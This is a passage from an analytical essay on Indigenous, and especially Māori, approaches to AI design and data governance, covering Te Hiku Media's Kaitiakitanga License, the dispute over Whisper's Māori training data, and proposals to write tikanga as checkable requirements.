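Aboriginal Australians use "Country" for land that is inseparable from its people and, in Abdilla's approach, has an intelligence and agency of its own. Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Out of the Black Box*, present Country Centred Design as an alternative to human-centred design, which puts human needs above those of every other being. It has four cycles:

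- Culture: the team builds relationships with the Traditional Custodians of the place and comes under their authority. It also considers who should sit at the table, taking account of gender, age, language, education and locality.
- Research: the team asks how Country and its communities have solved similar problems over very long periods, and checks the answers with knowledge-holders.
- Strategy: the team uses what it has learned to make the main design decisions.
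- Technology: the team writes technical requirements only after successful tests with the communities where the project takes place.

Under this method, the choice of technology should come last, but a client who asks for an app has already made that choice. The method could also lead to something other than software.

Abdilla and three colleagues used it in an online incubator in 2021, under the authority of the Wiradjuri and Yuin elder Bronwyn Penrith. They considered the Working Group's 2020 paper a good ethical start but not specific enough for software engineers. They regard protocols as precise enough to determine, for example, where a young person should look when addressing a senior elder of the opposite sex.

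Their main trial applied an Aboriginal kinship system to genetic computing. A genetic program generates many candidate solutions, combines pairs of them to produce "offspring", and repeats this over generations. ANAT's *Indigenous Protocols and Artificial Intelligence Prototype 2021* describes basing the algorithms on the system's marriage laws. Rules about who may marry whom could plausibly help because such programs tend to stall when the candidates become too alike.

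Abdilla and colleagues call their findings "encouraging", but they call the attempt quixotic and expect any artificial model of evolution to be reductive. To show that the kinship rules help, they would need to compare them with an ordinary genetic algorithm on the same problem. A shorter account, *IP//AI* (Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), adds a thought experiment called Sugarbagscape, a simulated landscape in which clan territories act as law and regulate when its inhabitants breed, harvest and migrate.

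The wish to write protocols into code persists in recent work. *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (2025), by Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues, sets out a vision for 2035 in which developers encode Indigenous protocols as rules within AI systems. Some Māori authors have similarly begun to write tikanga as checkable requirements.

Trainees showed more recent prototypes in Montréal in July 2026. Besides the dental-care app, BetaKit describes Landlens, which uses public data to analyse the cumulative effects of land development, and Portage, a platform for schoolteachers trained on cultural knowledge. The developers designed the tools to run locally, with no data leaving the community's network. Ali Lang, who helped create Portage, called its data-governance layer "our foundation". These results concern design and do not yet show that the tools work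 well, because BetaKit reports pitches, with no figures from a classroom or clinic.

### Is this simply participatory design?

One objection is that the guidelines are largely a new vocabulary for participatory design, a sound method in which the people who will use a system help to create it. Good practitioners already work with a specific community, examine their own assumptions and give participants real power. CSIRO's *Indigenous techno-ethics* describes Abdilla's approach partly as collaboration and co-design. On this view, the success of Hua Kiʻi's team shows only that developers should involve language experts from the start.

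Defenders can reply that participatory design normally considers only the people who take part. Kite also counts the ore, the land around the mine and people not yet born as stakeholders, and she requires builders to give something before taking anything. Environmental engineers also trace products from mine to scrapyard, and Kite herself cites the American campaign for a right to repair. But the engineers usually measure damage to reduce it, whereas Kite treats extraction as part of an exchange with beings who are owed something in return.

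The reply successfully explains what the guidelines add, but these additions are also the least tested part. Hua Kiʻi was a week's work on a dictionary that ran on ordinary phones, so it could not show whether a team can meet its duties to a mine or to the seventh generation.

Data centres would be a better test. Barrowcliffe and colleagues propose to offset the effects of data centres on Country through sustainable design and carbon offsets. This is hard to reconcile with "do no harm", because a carbon credit from elsewhere does not help the river beside a data centre. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025), a developer from Hawaiʻi island says he and his colleagues make sure the data centres they build are *pono* in their environmental impact. Arista's measure of *pono* would also include the people who live nearby.

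## The view that communities should be guardians of the data AI learns from

Many Māori technologists start with the data, because a team can follow protocol at every design meeting and still train its model on recordings that nobody agreed to share. In a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, Amber Craig described information as a living *taonga*, a treasure that people must protect, and said that communities should steward it rather than own it. According to *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Craig fears that the value of Māori data will leave Māori communities if they keep giving it to organisations that "don't care about us".

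Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster that Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona run in the far north of Aotearoa, has written this view into terms developers must sign.

### Thirty years of recordings

Five iwi collectively own Te Hiku: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. It opened as a radio station in Kaitaia in December 1990. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's own account, describes a programme on which Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders in the Māori spoken in the region. Staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to important meetings and the openings of ancestral houses.

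By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of this audio, but transcribing it by hand was slow. A grant in 2018 paid for Kōrero Māori, a project to teach computers the language. Volunteers used an app to record themselves speaking and contributed more than 300 hours in its first ten days, according to *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The team combined these recordings with 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers to train its first speech-to-text systems. 1619 Education's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that Jones and Mahelona bought a powerful AI computer at half price and put it in a back room of the station.

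This work produced several tools, including Kaituhi, which transcribes Māori audio, and Rongo, which lets learners practise their pronunciation. Both belong to a wider effort that includes Papa Reo, a language platform with government research funding.

Te Hiku attributes its success in collecting recordings partly to the trust it had built with Māori communities. That trust also limits what it can do with the recordings, because someone who reads sentences aloud to help revive the language is not agreeing to let a company sell the result.

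### Why Te Hiku declined open licensing

An open licence lets anyone copy a work, change it and build on it, usually without asking. Te Hiku recognises the importance of open-source technology but argues that open licences don't benefit everyone equally. Most Māori lack the money, engineers and computers to make use of an open archive, whereas a large company could quickly turn one into a product. Te Hiku writes that by simply opening its data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Mahelona told the ITU that Māori would then have the "privilege" of paying for services made from their own ancestors' knowledge.

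Te Hiku applies this argument to data much more than to software. The ITU describes the Kōrero Māori app as open source, and Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, urges communities to embrace open software and hardware but to keep their data off "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. The distinction is reasonable because an interview with an elder who has died, unlike code, cannot be redone.

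Withholding everything would also do harm. Te Hiku's account acknowledges that communities, fearing exploitation, sometimes withhold knowledge even from their own people, and so stop passing it on. About 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North, so Te Hiku has to put recordings online to reach them. It wrote its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship, so that it could share the material under set conditions.

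### What a developer agrees to

Suppose a company wants to add live Māori captions to a phone app for deaf people. It applies to use the Papa Reo API, which would let the app send speech to Te Hiku's system for processing.

The licence first establishes that Te Hiku holds the data as kaitiaki, or guardian, and does not claim to own it. The same principle covers tools made from the data. This matters for AI because a company may not need the original tapes once it has trained a model on them.

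The terms on benefit are broader. Anyone who uses the data must respect the *mana* of the people it came from, and any benefit must go back to the source and support Te Hiku's work on the language. Captions for deaf Māori speakers would probably satisfy this. But the principle sets no percentage, so the company and Te Hiku would still have to negotiate a fair return.

The prohibitions are easier to apply. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists those in the API licence: surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora (large collections of language data), mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. The ITU's summary of the Kaitiakitanga License adds discrimination and human rights violations.

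The ban on corpora stops a company that Te Hiku has refused from running years of Māori radio through the API and using the transcripts to train a rival system. Read literally, though, it also stops a hapū historian from transcribing her grandparents' interviews for a public collection unless Te Hiku makes an exception.

Requiring approval leaves the decision to the community. Te Hiku handles requests for its data and tools according to tikanga, and everyone who wants the API must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for a prohibited purpose. The caption company therefore knows whom to ask, but not how long an answer will take or what would justify a refusal.

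Te Hiku calls the text "a living license" that "will evolve as we see fit". This is sensible for a guardian, since nobody drafting terms for speech recognition could foresee every later use of a voice. But a company may hesitate to spend two years building a product under terms that can change. A signed agreement could reduce that risk by stating which version applies and how much notice Te Hiku must give before changing it.

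Te Hiku has written separate licences for different products, and Kukutai mentions those for Rongo, the API and Whare Kōrero, an app to which tribal radio stations upload programmes. A government innovation lab also uses the Kaitiakitanga License by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. Under the policy in Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, staff embed the licence or a reference to it in each image, report or video, so that the conditions are not lost by accident. This helps honest users, but someone collecting files automatically could still ignore the licence.

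### Taiuru's licences and the choice of guardian

If a speaker from another region records herself on Kōrero Māori, an app run by five Far North iwi, the word "guardian" does not settle whose tikanga governs the recording.

In *Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, the Māori scholar Karaitiana Taiuru (2021) adapts Te Hiku's text into six licences, though at one point he counts five. One covers Māori data generally, and the others cover the data of an iwi, a hapū, a marae (a community's meeting ground) or its council, a Māori organisation, and a *whānau* (extended family). The licences have nearly the same wording but name different guardians. Taiuru argues that no single body represents all Māori, and he expects people will increasingly identify data by the group it comes from.

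All six end with the same rule, that anyone may freely use and distribute the data with the licence attached, but nobody may sell it or use it commercially. This allows freer access than the API licence but restricts trade more. A university could train a research model on a hapū's recordings without signing anything, while the hapū's own language business would need separate permission to sell a dictionary made from them. The rule covers only "data", so it is unclear whether the university could give its model to a company.

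Each text also states that the guardians will provide access as they "deem fit" through their own customs. A student who finds the recordings online could follow the rule and copy them, or defer to the guardians and write to the hapū first. A group that adopts one of these licences should decide which sentence takes priority.

Taiuru's definition of Māori data includes anything that "may affect" Māori, which would cover electricity prices and weather records. He has a reason to define it so broadly, since officials can harm a community with data that never mentions it, but an outside developer could not tell from this definition when to ask permission.

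### OCAP, CARE and an African licence

Under the OCAP principles, a First Nation owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. It controls how others collect and use that information, has access to data about itself wherever it is held, and keeps physical possession of the data to protect its ownership, control and access. Because ownership is collective, no single member is entitled to sell the archive. Hospitals and government departments already understand ownership, which gives it an advantage over guardianship, but guardianship better expresses the duty to people who are not yet born.

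The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, a scientific standard for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A repository can satisfy FAIR by making a set of recordings easy to download, even if the speakers' community objects. CARE gives the repository's managers a reason to consult that community first. But CARE does not list banned uses, and a company that violates it does not breach a contract.

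The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, from the University of Pretoria, also addresses unequal resources, by giving users in African and other developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere, who are expected to provide some benefit in return. This meets part of Te Hiku's objection to open licences without requiring anyone to approve each request. But a local firm with a harmful purpose would also get the easier terms, whereas Te Hiku's case-by-case approval is meant to catch such purposes.

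### What guardianship adds to copyright and privacy law

Suppose a company wants to use a 1992 radio interview in which an elder, who has since died, describes her hapū's fishing grounds and names the people who taught her about them. Copyright in the recording usually belongs to whoever made it, lasts for a fixed term, and does not cover the knowledge or the dialect. Privacy law mainly protects living individuals, and Kukutai points out that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The hapū might therefore have no say under either law over how the company uses the interview.

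Guardianship gives the hapū a say because of its relationship to the knowledge, and that say does not expire. One audiovisual archive has built this into its procedures through a framework, published on the news site Scoop, that puts kaitiaki on an equal footing with depositors and copyright holders. To qualify as kaitiaki, a person or group must show a genealogical connection, or a calling, that obliges them to safeguard the material. If a broadcaster owned the 1992 recording and wanted to license it, the archive would also hear from the hapū, but equal footing would not settle a disagreement between them.

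Guardianship also conflicts with the rights of individuals. Soon after Te Hiku released the first version of its app, a translation company in the United States asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team regarded this as "indigenous data theft". Under ordinary law, if an adult freely agrees to record her voice for a company, nothing is stolen from her or anyone else. Taiuru's principles would sometimes put the rights of the group above hers. A defender could say that her idioms and stories came from other people, who have an interest in how their words are used. But if the same reasoning covered every use of the language, a Māori voice actor could not take a job without her relatives' consent. The defence is much stronger for a family's genealogy or a sacred chant than for a list of everyday sentences.

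The main weakness of guardianship is that it lacks a legal remedy. Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, upholds Māori authority over taonga (treasures), and New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a taonga. But the treaty's obligations fall on the Crown, so they offer a better basis for a claim against the government than against a software company in California.

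### Whom a licence binds

If the caption company used the API to track callers, Te Hiku could cut off its access and sue for breach of contract. Cutting off access is quicker, and it is possible because the company has no copy of the model. A company with its own copy could keep using it during the lawsuit.

Specific terms are also easier to enforce. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, published conditions for an arrangement involving Te Hiku, under which nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the taonga in any form beyond what the parties agreed. It also includes a review of whether the tools have improved at handling dialect and transcribing names that people no longer use. A judge could apply those terms, but to enforce the API licence's ban on anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty, a judge would first have to decide which version of the principles applied, probably with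 help from Māori experts.

A licence attached to a public file works as permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid. Even a licence written to replace ownership therefore relies on ownership law when someone obtains the recordings without signing anything. If that person copies the file and ignores the conditions, the guardian's best claim is usually for copyright infringement. That claim may fail if the copyright has expired or belongs to someone else, or if the country concerned allows copying to train AI.

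Other Indigenous programmers have noticed the problem. Contributors to *indigenous oss license*, a project to write an open-source software licence with Indigenous values, say they want it to "hold up in a court of law" and will need to balance that against their other aims.

### Whisper

Outsiders' use of Indigenous language data became a practical problem in September 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes many languages and translates them into English. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of those hours, about 0.2%, were in te reo Māori.

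Te Hiku's team replied publicly in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They called it ground-breaking that one model could transcribe so many languages, and contrasted the silence about Whisper with the loud criticism of image generators for using artists' work. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to the post and quoted its main questions: where did the developers get Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make a derived work and then "open source the derivation"? Te Hiku had declined open licensing for its own archive, but with Whisper, OpenAI had chosen it for Māori speech in general.

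The dispute continued on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a thread titled *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori to establish how others may use their data, and retraining Whisper without the language. sanchit-gandhi replied that OpenAI had scraped the audio from the web and kept the dataset private, so only OpenAI could retrain the model. He suggested a setting that would stop a copy of Whisper from choosing Māori as its output language. This would work only for people who chose to use it, and it would not remove what the model had learned.

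Mahelona then joined the thread. He explained that his side wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how the developers had obtained it, and was not asking for the data itself. He asked in particular about FLEURS, a set of recordings in 102 languages. Sanchit-gandhi answered that native speakers had read translated sentences aloud for it, and that OpenAI had used it to test Whisper, not to train it. He had no more details to give about the 1,381 hours of training audio.

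Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI could establish whether Te Hiku's recordings were among them. Te Hiku would have had to show that they were before it could complain that anyone had broken its licence. OpenAI had also never signed the API agreement. A law requiring developers to disclose their sources would therefore help a guardian more than a stricter licence.

Campaigners were still asking for legal protection in 2026. In June, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger safeguards. New Zealand's Human Rights Commission has called for Māori data sovereignty to be central to how the country develops and governs AI. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*, the Commission's report gives the government the main responsibility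 for acting on this through law, policy and funding. The recommendation does not give communities a right to sue, but the government could create one.

### Keeping the data out of reach

Communities can also rely on physical control, the "possession" in OCAP. In 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for the national forum of iwi leaders, launched a storage network called Te Pā Tūwatawata. It encrypts everything a group deposits, and only that group has the keys. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) quotes the project's principal adviser, Erena Mikaere, as saying that a nation's sovereignty "stops at the server door" if it doesn't control its digital infrastructure.

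Encryption protects a recording from people who would never read a licence, which no contract can do. It suits a genealogy that a family wants to keep among its members. It cannot protect material that others already hold, which Mikaere noted includes much of the old audio and video. It is also poorly suited to a radio station, whose purpose is to be heard. A scraper might copy any interview that Te Hiku puts online for relatives in Auckland or Sydney.

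### Would open data serve the language better?

Many people will use te reo Māori, if at all, in the general products already on their phones. If guardians withhold the best recordings, the companies behind those products will train on whatever else they can find, and learners will hear the result. Mikaere says large models already give answers in Māori, or about the Māori world, that are not necessarily true. On this argument, Te Hiku's refusal could worsen the harm it is meant to prevent.

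In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru makes a related criticism from within Māori debate, arguing that no person or iwi owns the language and that everyone should use it everywhere. He names the translation company in Te Hiku's complaint as Lionbridge, and writes that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest because it was competing for the same work. He does not trust the companies either. In a story he retells, Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash, uses it to call up her wind, and refuses to give it back. Taiuru concludes that people lose control of a voice once someone records it, and he describes Māori speech recognition as colonisation whether Māori or outsiders build it. Te Hiku can fairly answer that it claims guardianship of recordings, not the language, but whoever controls the best recordings has a large advantage in building the tools.

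Jones responds to the wider objection by arguing that quality matters more than coverage. He told Scoop that knowingly harming a language can be "worse than doing nothing at all". He said developers should measure their systems against Māori standards, and the country should invest in local data science and in Māori organisations that are proficient in the language.

Some evidence supports him. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92% accurate and cites *Time* magazine for the claim that it outperformed similar attempts by large international companies. Large models have improved a great deal since then, but the result still shows that a small organisation with carefully chosen recordings could compete at this task.

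A Māori-controlled synthetic voice from the University of Waikato needed even less data. Kingsley Eng, a master's student, trained it on roughly 2,200 sentences from one expert speaker of the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. His supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, said that people close to the speaker struggled to tell it from her real voice. Google also funded the project, without being asked and without restrictions, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026). This suggests that a large company can support a language without first taking over its archive.

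These successes are in speech, where developers can do a lot with a modest number of good recordings. The objection is stronger for a general assistant that can discuss physics homework in Māori, which needs far more text and computing power than a radio station or a master's student can supply. Te Hiku's licence would not rule out an agreement with the maker of such an assistant, provided the benefit came back to Māori and Te Hiku kept its say over later uses. The company would have to accept conditions on data of the kind that OpenAI took from the web for Whisper.

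## The view that tikanga can be written as checkable requirements

A company that agreed to Te Hiku's conditions would still have to tell its engineers what to do with each file. Since 2018 several Māori groups have written relevant guidance, which has gradually become more specific. At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, Karaitiana Taiuru presented a specification that expresses tikanga as design requirements for developers.

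A requirement is checkable if two people who examined the same system separately would agree on whether it complied. "Keep the recordings on a computer in New Zealand" is checkable, but "honour the recordings" is not.

### Principles for data and for algorithms

Much of this work starts from *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), a brief by Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network. The brief contains sixteen short statements under six headings: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship.

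Some of the statements are nearly checkable. One requires the information that accompanies a dataset to cover at least its origin, the purpose and context of its collection, and the parties involved. An auditor could look for those details. Another requires organisations to store Māori data in New Zealand "whenever possible", but a company with an American server could claim that local storage was not possible. A third requires projects to uphold the dignity of Māori communities, and two careful auditors might disagree about whether a project had done so.

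The final statement leaves Māori to decide which data are tapu (controlled access) and which are noa (open access). It does not specify which Māori, so a developer with recordings from three hapū would not know whom to ask.

*Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), from the New Zealand research programme Tikanga in Technology, applies the same six headings to software. Suppose a council buys a program to predict which households will fall behind on their property taxes. The 2018 brief would cover the records the council enters about Māori households, but the 2023 principles would also cover the program itself, even if its developer trained it entirely on Australian records. Māori could challenge predictions about them, and while building the program, the developer would have to create a way to correct mistakes.

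An auditor could check for a complaints procedure. The statement on consent is much harder to satisfy, because a Māori community must agree to both the development and the use of an algorithm before anyone applies it to them. A hapū can give or refuse that agreement for its own archive, but a national tax system affects every hapū at once, and the principles contain no procedure for cases where some agree and others refuse.

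### Te Kāhui Raraunga's models for government

Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023) wrote *Māori Data Governance Model* for the whole public service. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the iwi leaders' data trust, published it, and Caleb Moses, who assembled the dictionary for Hua Kiʻi, was a co-author. The Model divides the work into eight areas, including collection, protection and classification, and includes questions for agencies to ask themselves, such as which of the Māori data they hold they should return. Kukutai and colleagues left out a step-by-step procedure because they thought agencies would have to work out the details in their own contexts.

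Kukutai and colleagues' proposal for recording consent comes close to an engineering requirement. Each dataset would carry flags, which software can read, showing whether an agency may share it, combine it with other data or use it for a particular purpose. When an agency merged two datasets, the record of consent would stay with each part. But the researchers also call consent "an ongoing and negotiated process rather than a check-box exercise", and they describe how it can go out of date, as when a child whose parents consented grows up or the person who consented dies. A flag could allow for this if it were dated and someone were responsible for asking again.

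Consultation had shown that Māori wanted far more than voluntary principles, and the authors also feared that the Model would become voluntary guidance if nobody had authority to enforce it. The options they list include audits, public registers of breaches, and bans on sending certain kinds of Māori data overseas. A suitable power already existed under the Public Service Act, which lets the official who leads a subject across government set standards that departments must follow, with a minister's approval. In 2023 there were four such standards for data, covering dates of birth, names, street addresses, and gender and sex. The same power could be used to set a standard for labelling Māori data.

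Te Kāhui Raraunga added a framework for AI in October 2025. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), it provides for regular monitoring for bias and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice emerges. The trust also wants a public register of the algorithms agencies use, and an independent body to monitor them. Anyone could check whether a system was on the register. But to monitor for bias, someone must decide how large a gap in errors between Māori and other people is too large, and RNZ mentions no figure.

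Official advice to businesses is still general. *Māori Data and AI*, on data.govt.nz, advises them to avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission, and to take "more extensive measures" with anything tapu. It doesn't specify those measures, and officials expect more detailed guidance to replace the page.

### Taiuru's specification

Taiuru's specification has 80 mandatory design requirements, based on tikanga and the principles of Te Tiriti, that apply at each stage of an AI system's life. Te Ao Māori News, which reported on his workshop, describes the specification as a step-by-step guide for Māori-owned companies that commit to protecting Māori data. The article quotes none of the requirements, so readers can't judge from it how many are checkable, and it doesn't identify who would check them.

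Taiuru's best argument for mandatory requirements concerns organisations that say they hold no Māori data. He said agencies and companies had been telling him this for 12 years because they had never labelled any data as Māori. Some of them held DNA samples, of which perhaps 15% came from Māori. An organisation that believes it holds no Māori data can endorse every principle about respecting such data without changing what it does. A requirement to search for the data first would be harder to avoid.

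He had already put that search first in a framework he presented to archivists and record-keepers in March 2026. ARANZ's *A practical framework for implementing Māori AI and Data Governance and Sovereignty* (2026) lists four steps, in which an organisation defines Māori data, engages with the communities that are its guardians, labels the data by sensitivity, and builds principles based on tikanga and Te Tiriti into its existing rules.

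Both frameworks label data as noa, tapu or rāhui. Under the November specification, developers can use noa data in an AI system but must consult the kaitiaki before using tapu data. Rāhui data are too sacred to enter an AI system, so they stay offline, and the relevant Māori authority decides how to manage them. The 2018 brief had only the noa and tapu classes.

### Sorting a hapū's tapes

Suppose a Māori-owned company is building a transcription tool, and a hapū offers 300 digitised tapes from its marae. The hapū's kaitiaki listen to the first three and classify them.

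| Tape | Class | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Netball results from local radio, 1988 | Noa | Adds it to the training data |
| An elder describing eel weirs and the families who kept them | Tapu | Consults the kaitiaki before any use |
| A burial chant | Rāhui | Leaves it offline with the hapū |

Another hapū might classify the same tapes differently. The company can follow these labels without knowing the reasons for them, which helps an engineer who has never attended a burial at that marae.

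The other 297 tapes have no labels. To save the kaitiaki weeks of listening, the company might run them all through an existing speech recogniser and search the transcripts for sensitive words. That would put every rāhui tape among them into an AI system before anyone had classified it. A safer rule would treat an unlabelled tape as rāhui until the kaitiaki have heard it. The work would be slow, and the hapū would need people with the time and knowledge to do it.

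One tape has twenty minutes of netball results followed by a grandmother reciting her family's genealogy. Labelling the whole tape would stop the company from using the netball results, but labelling only the genealogy would require somebody to cut the tape, and the hapū may object to that too. Noa tapes can also become sensitive in combination, because a few hundred sports reports with surnames and home villages could help a program work out who is related to whom.

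The word "consult" leaves the largest gap, because the company has consulted the kaitiaki about its plan for the eel-weir tape even if they refuse. The 2018 brief makes free, prior and informed consent the basis for collecting and using all data from or about Māori, so even the netball results would need it. The two texts are consistent if noa means that a community has already agreed to general use, and if kaitiaki can veto the use of tapu data. Taiuru may have written both points into the 80 requirements, but a developer who knew only the published summary could reasonably read it as requiring consultation but not consent.

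Communities often impose a rāhui for a limited period, for example on fishing after a drowning. A tape might likewise be closed for a year after a death and then reopened. Its label would need a review date and the name of the person or body entitled to lift the restriction.

According to Te Ao Māori News, the framework also allows people to withdraw their data and go elsewhere if a system proves biased or racist against Māori. For the hapū's tapes, this could mean taking the files back from the company's server. However, returning the files does not change a model the company has already trained on them.

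### Mana, tapu, mauri and hau

Tikanga in Technology's Māori Data Privacy Framework uses four concepts where Taiuru's specification uses classes: mana (authority and prestige), tapu (sacredness or restriction), mauri (life force) and hau (vital essence). Each comes with directives to guide decisions. A tape could fall under more than one of these concepts, whereas it can have only one of Taiuru's labels.

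In *The Māori Data Privacy Framework*, Clark, Kukutai and colleagues (2025) tried out the framework with Ngāti Tiipa, a hapū of the Waikato region. Since 2018 Ngāti Tiipa has been building a digital archive of ancestors born between 1750 and 1900. Much of it comes from public sources such as old newspapers and Māori Land Court minute books, but the hapū regards the collection as taonga because its members have selected and arranged the records to connect living people with their ancestors.

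That research has sometimes uncovered trauma within families. Ngāti Tiipa therefore plans to let descendants register for an account so that it can confirm their links to particular ancestors. It is also considering how to show some lines of descent only to direct descendants. To do this, the software would have to identify each user and check how they were related to the person in the record. A label on the record would not be enough by itself, because the same record would have to be open to a great-granddaughter but not to her neighbour.

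The assessors found the framework's questions useful for starting discussion within the hapū, for example about which data are collective and which are personal. They also found that the four concepts overlap, "which presents a challenge" in practice, and that *whanaungatanga*, or relationships, was missing. They asked for practical examples and a list of tips for getting started. Even people who had worked on data sovereignty for seven years wanted something more concrete than concepts, which gives Taiuru some support. The assessment was not independent, because members of the team behind the framework carried it out with the hapū's own researchers.

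Ngāti Tiipa also made it clearer whom a developer should consult, which no general specification can settle. In May 2024 a meeting of the hapū decided to reconvene its *rūnanga* (council), which first met in 1862, as the authority over its collective rights and interests.

### Did the earlier frameworks go unused?

Taiuru says he wrote the specification because Māori had been developing frameworks for 11 or 12 years and "no one actually operationalised them". He has some evidence from official information requests he sent to 31 government departments and Crown agents. ARANZ's announcement reports that most government bodies had no full-time staff for Māori data governance and no working definition of Māori data. The announcement also says that no local council had adopted any framework of this kind, but the requests went to central government, and it does not explain how he established this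 about councils.

As early as 2018, the Māori researcher Maui Hudson was turning the principles into assessment questions, including whether an agreement is specific about the purpose of the data and how far it gives effect to Te Mana Raraunga's principles (Hudson, 2018). He also wanted iwi or other Māori treaty partners to help judge whether a dataset came from a significant source. *Iwi Data Sovereignty*, by the iwi Te Roroa, gives guidance on putting the principles into practice within iwi boundaries, with a review at least once a year.

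Government bodies have also taken up parts of the work. The foreign ministry's *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024) includes a governance group, a roadmap and a detailed definition of Māori data. Te Papa's *AI Governance Policy* (2025) recognises that the national museum has requirements for Māori data governance. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Māori data* directs agencies to the 2023 Model, but says only that they "should consider" how their practices reflect Māori rights.

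Stats NZ, the national statistics office, went further, but its experience shows that an agency can apply a framework and still miss its main point. It described using a tikanga-based approach for the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large database that links records about people from across government. The approach adapts five existing tests of safety, covering people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Kukutai and colleagues object that the database has assumed public permission to link the records instead of relying on free, prior and informed consent. A researcher's project could therefore pass all five tests and still use data that people never agreed to share.

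Most of these are policies, strategies and questions, with no audit results. The November specification has none either. Te Ao Māori News describes it as still in its early stages and names no company that has passed or failed it.

The specification's requirements are also mandatory only for companies that choose to adopt it. Taiuru observed in *AI and data governance* (2025) that the government's AI strategy does not mention Te Tiriti. A ministry or an iwi could still write the specification into a contract. If the supplier then failed to meet the 80 listed items, the buyer would have a clearer case than if the contract had required only respect for tikanga.

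### The objection to checklists

The main objection to a checklist is that it detaches tikanga from the people who hold it. A developer could complete every item without forming a relationship with any hapū, then use the certificate to answer a hapū's complaint. Tikanga also varies between communities and changes over time, and a company might follow an older written version over what the people responsible for tikanga in a community say now.

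Taiuru himself once argued much of this case. His *Treaty of Waitangi/Te Tiriti and Māori Ethics Guidelines* (2020) called it "a great injustice" to create one set of ethics for all Māori data, because Māori culture is so diverse. He thought facial recognition and a system that learns te reo Māori needed very different ethics. His guidelines were therefore a starting point from which each project would write its own rules with expert Māori advisers. He also warned against altering tikanga for convenience, and said that anyone creating new tikanga must first know the traditional knowledge intimately.

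Taiuru may not have changed his mind. In the 2026 specification, he recognises that iwi, hapū, marae and schools are different parts of Māori society. If most of the 80 requirements concern procedure, such as finding the data, identifying the kaitiaki and recording what they decide, communities can still reach different results under their own tikanga. If many of the requirements prescribe the content of tikanga, his earlier objection applies to his own specification. For example, a rule that all genealogies are rāhui would already put Ngāti Tiipa in breach, because it puts genealogies online for its descendants.

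Other Māori practitioners put relationships before procedures, though they were not responding to Taiuru's specification. In an RNZ article that Te Ao Māori News republished, Erena Mikaere of Te Pā Tūwatawata, the Māori storage network, said her team did not want customers to sign up by pressing a button and receiving an invoice, so the service "starts with a conversation". Amber Craig's workshop at the summit covered the need to move past technical solutions. According to Te Ao Māori News, her marae, Papawai, is considering how to bring back data that others have taken about its land and water and host it on its own land. For Te Tira Whakamātaki, a Māori environmental organisation, a kaitiaki's duty depends on a genealogical link, which a compliance officer cannot acquire by training.

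A defender can answer that the compliance officer only has to make sure the engineers stop and consult a kaitiaki. Without a written requirement, this consultation depends on whether someone at the company happens to know and care, and Taiuru's 31 information requests suggest that usually nobody is responsible for it. Mikaere's storage network also combines the two approaches. Its staff begin with a conversation, and the encryption that follows works the same way for every customer.

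This answer works for requirements that send a decision back to a community. It is weaker on the quality of consultation, because a company can produce minutes of a ten-minute meeting with the wrong family member. An auditor could ask both the kaitiaki and the company how each consultation went, and count how often consultation changed the company's plans. If a company had consulted forty hapū and never changed its plans, the auditor would have good reason to look more closely.

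## The view that powerful AI should be met as a dangerous non-human being

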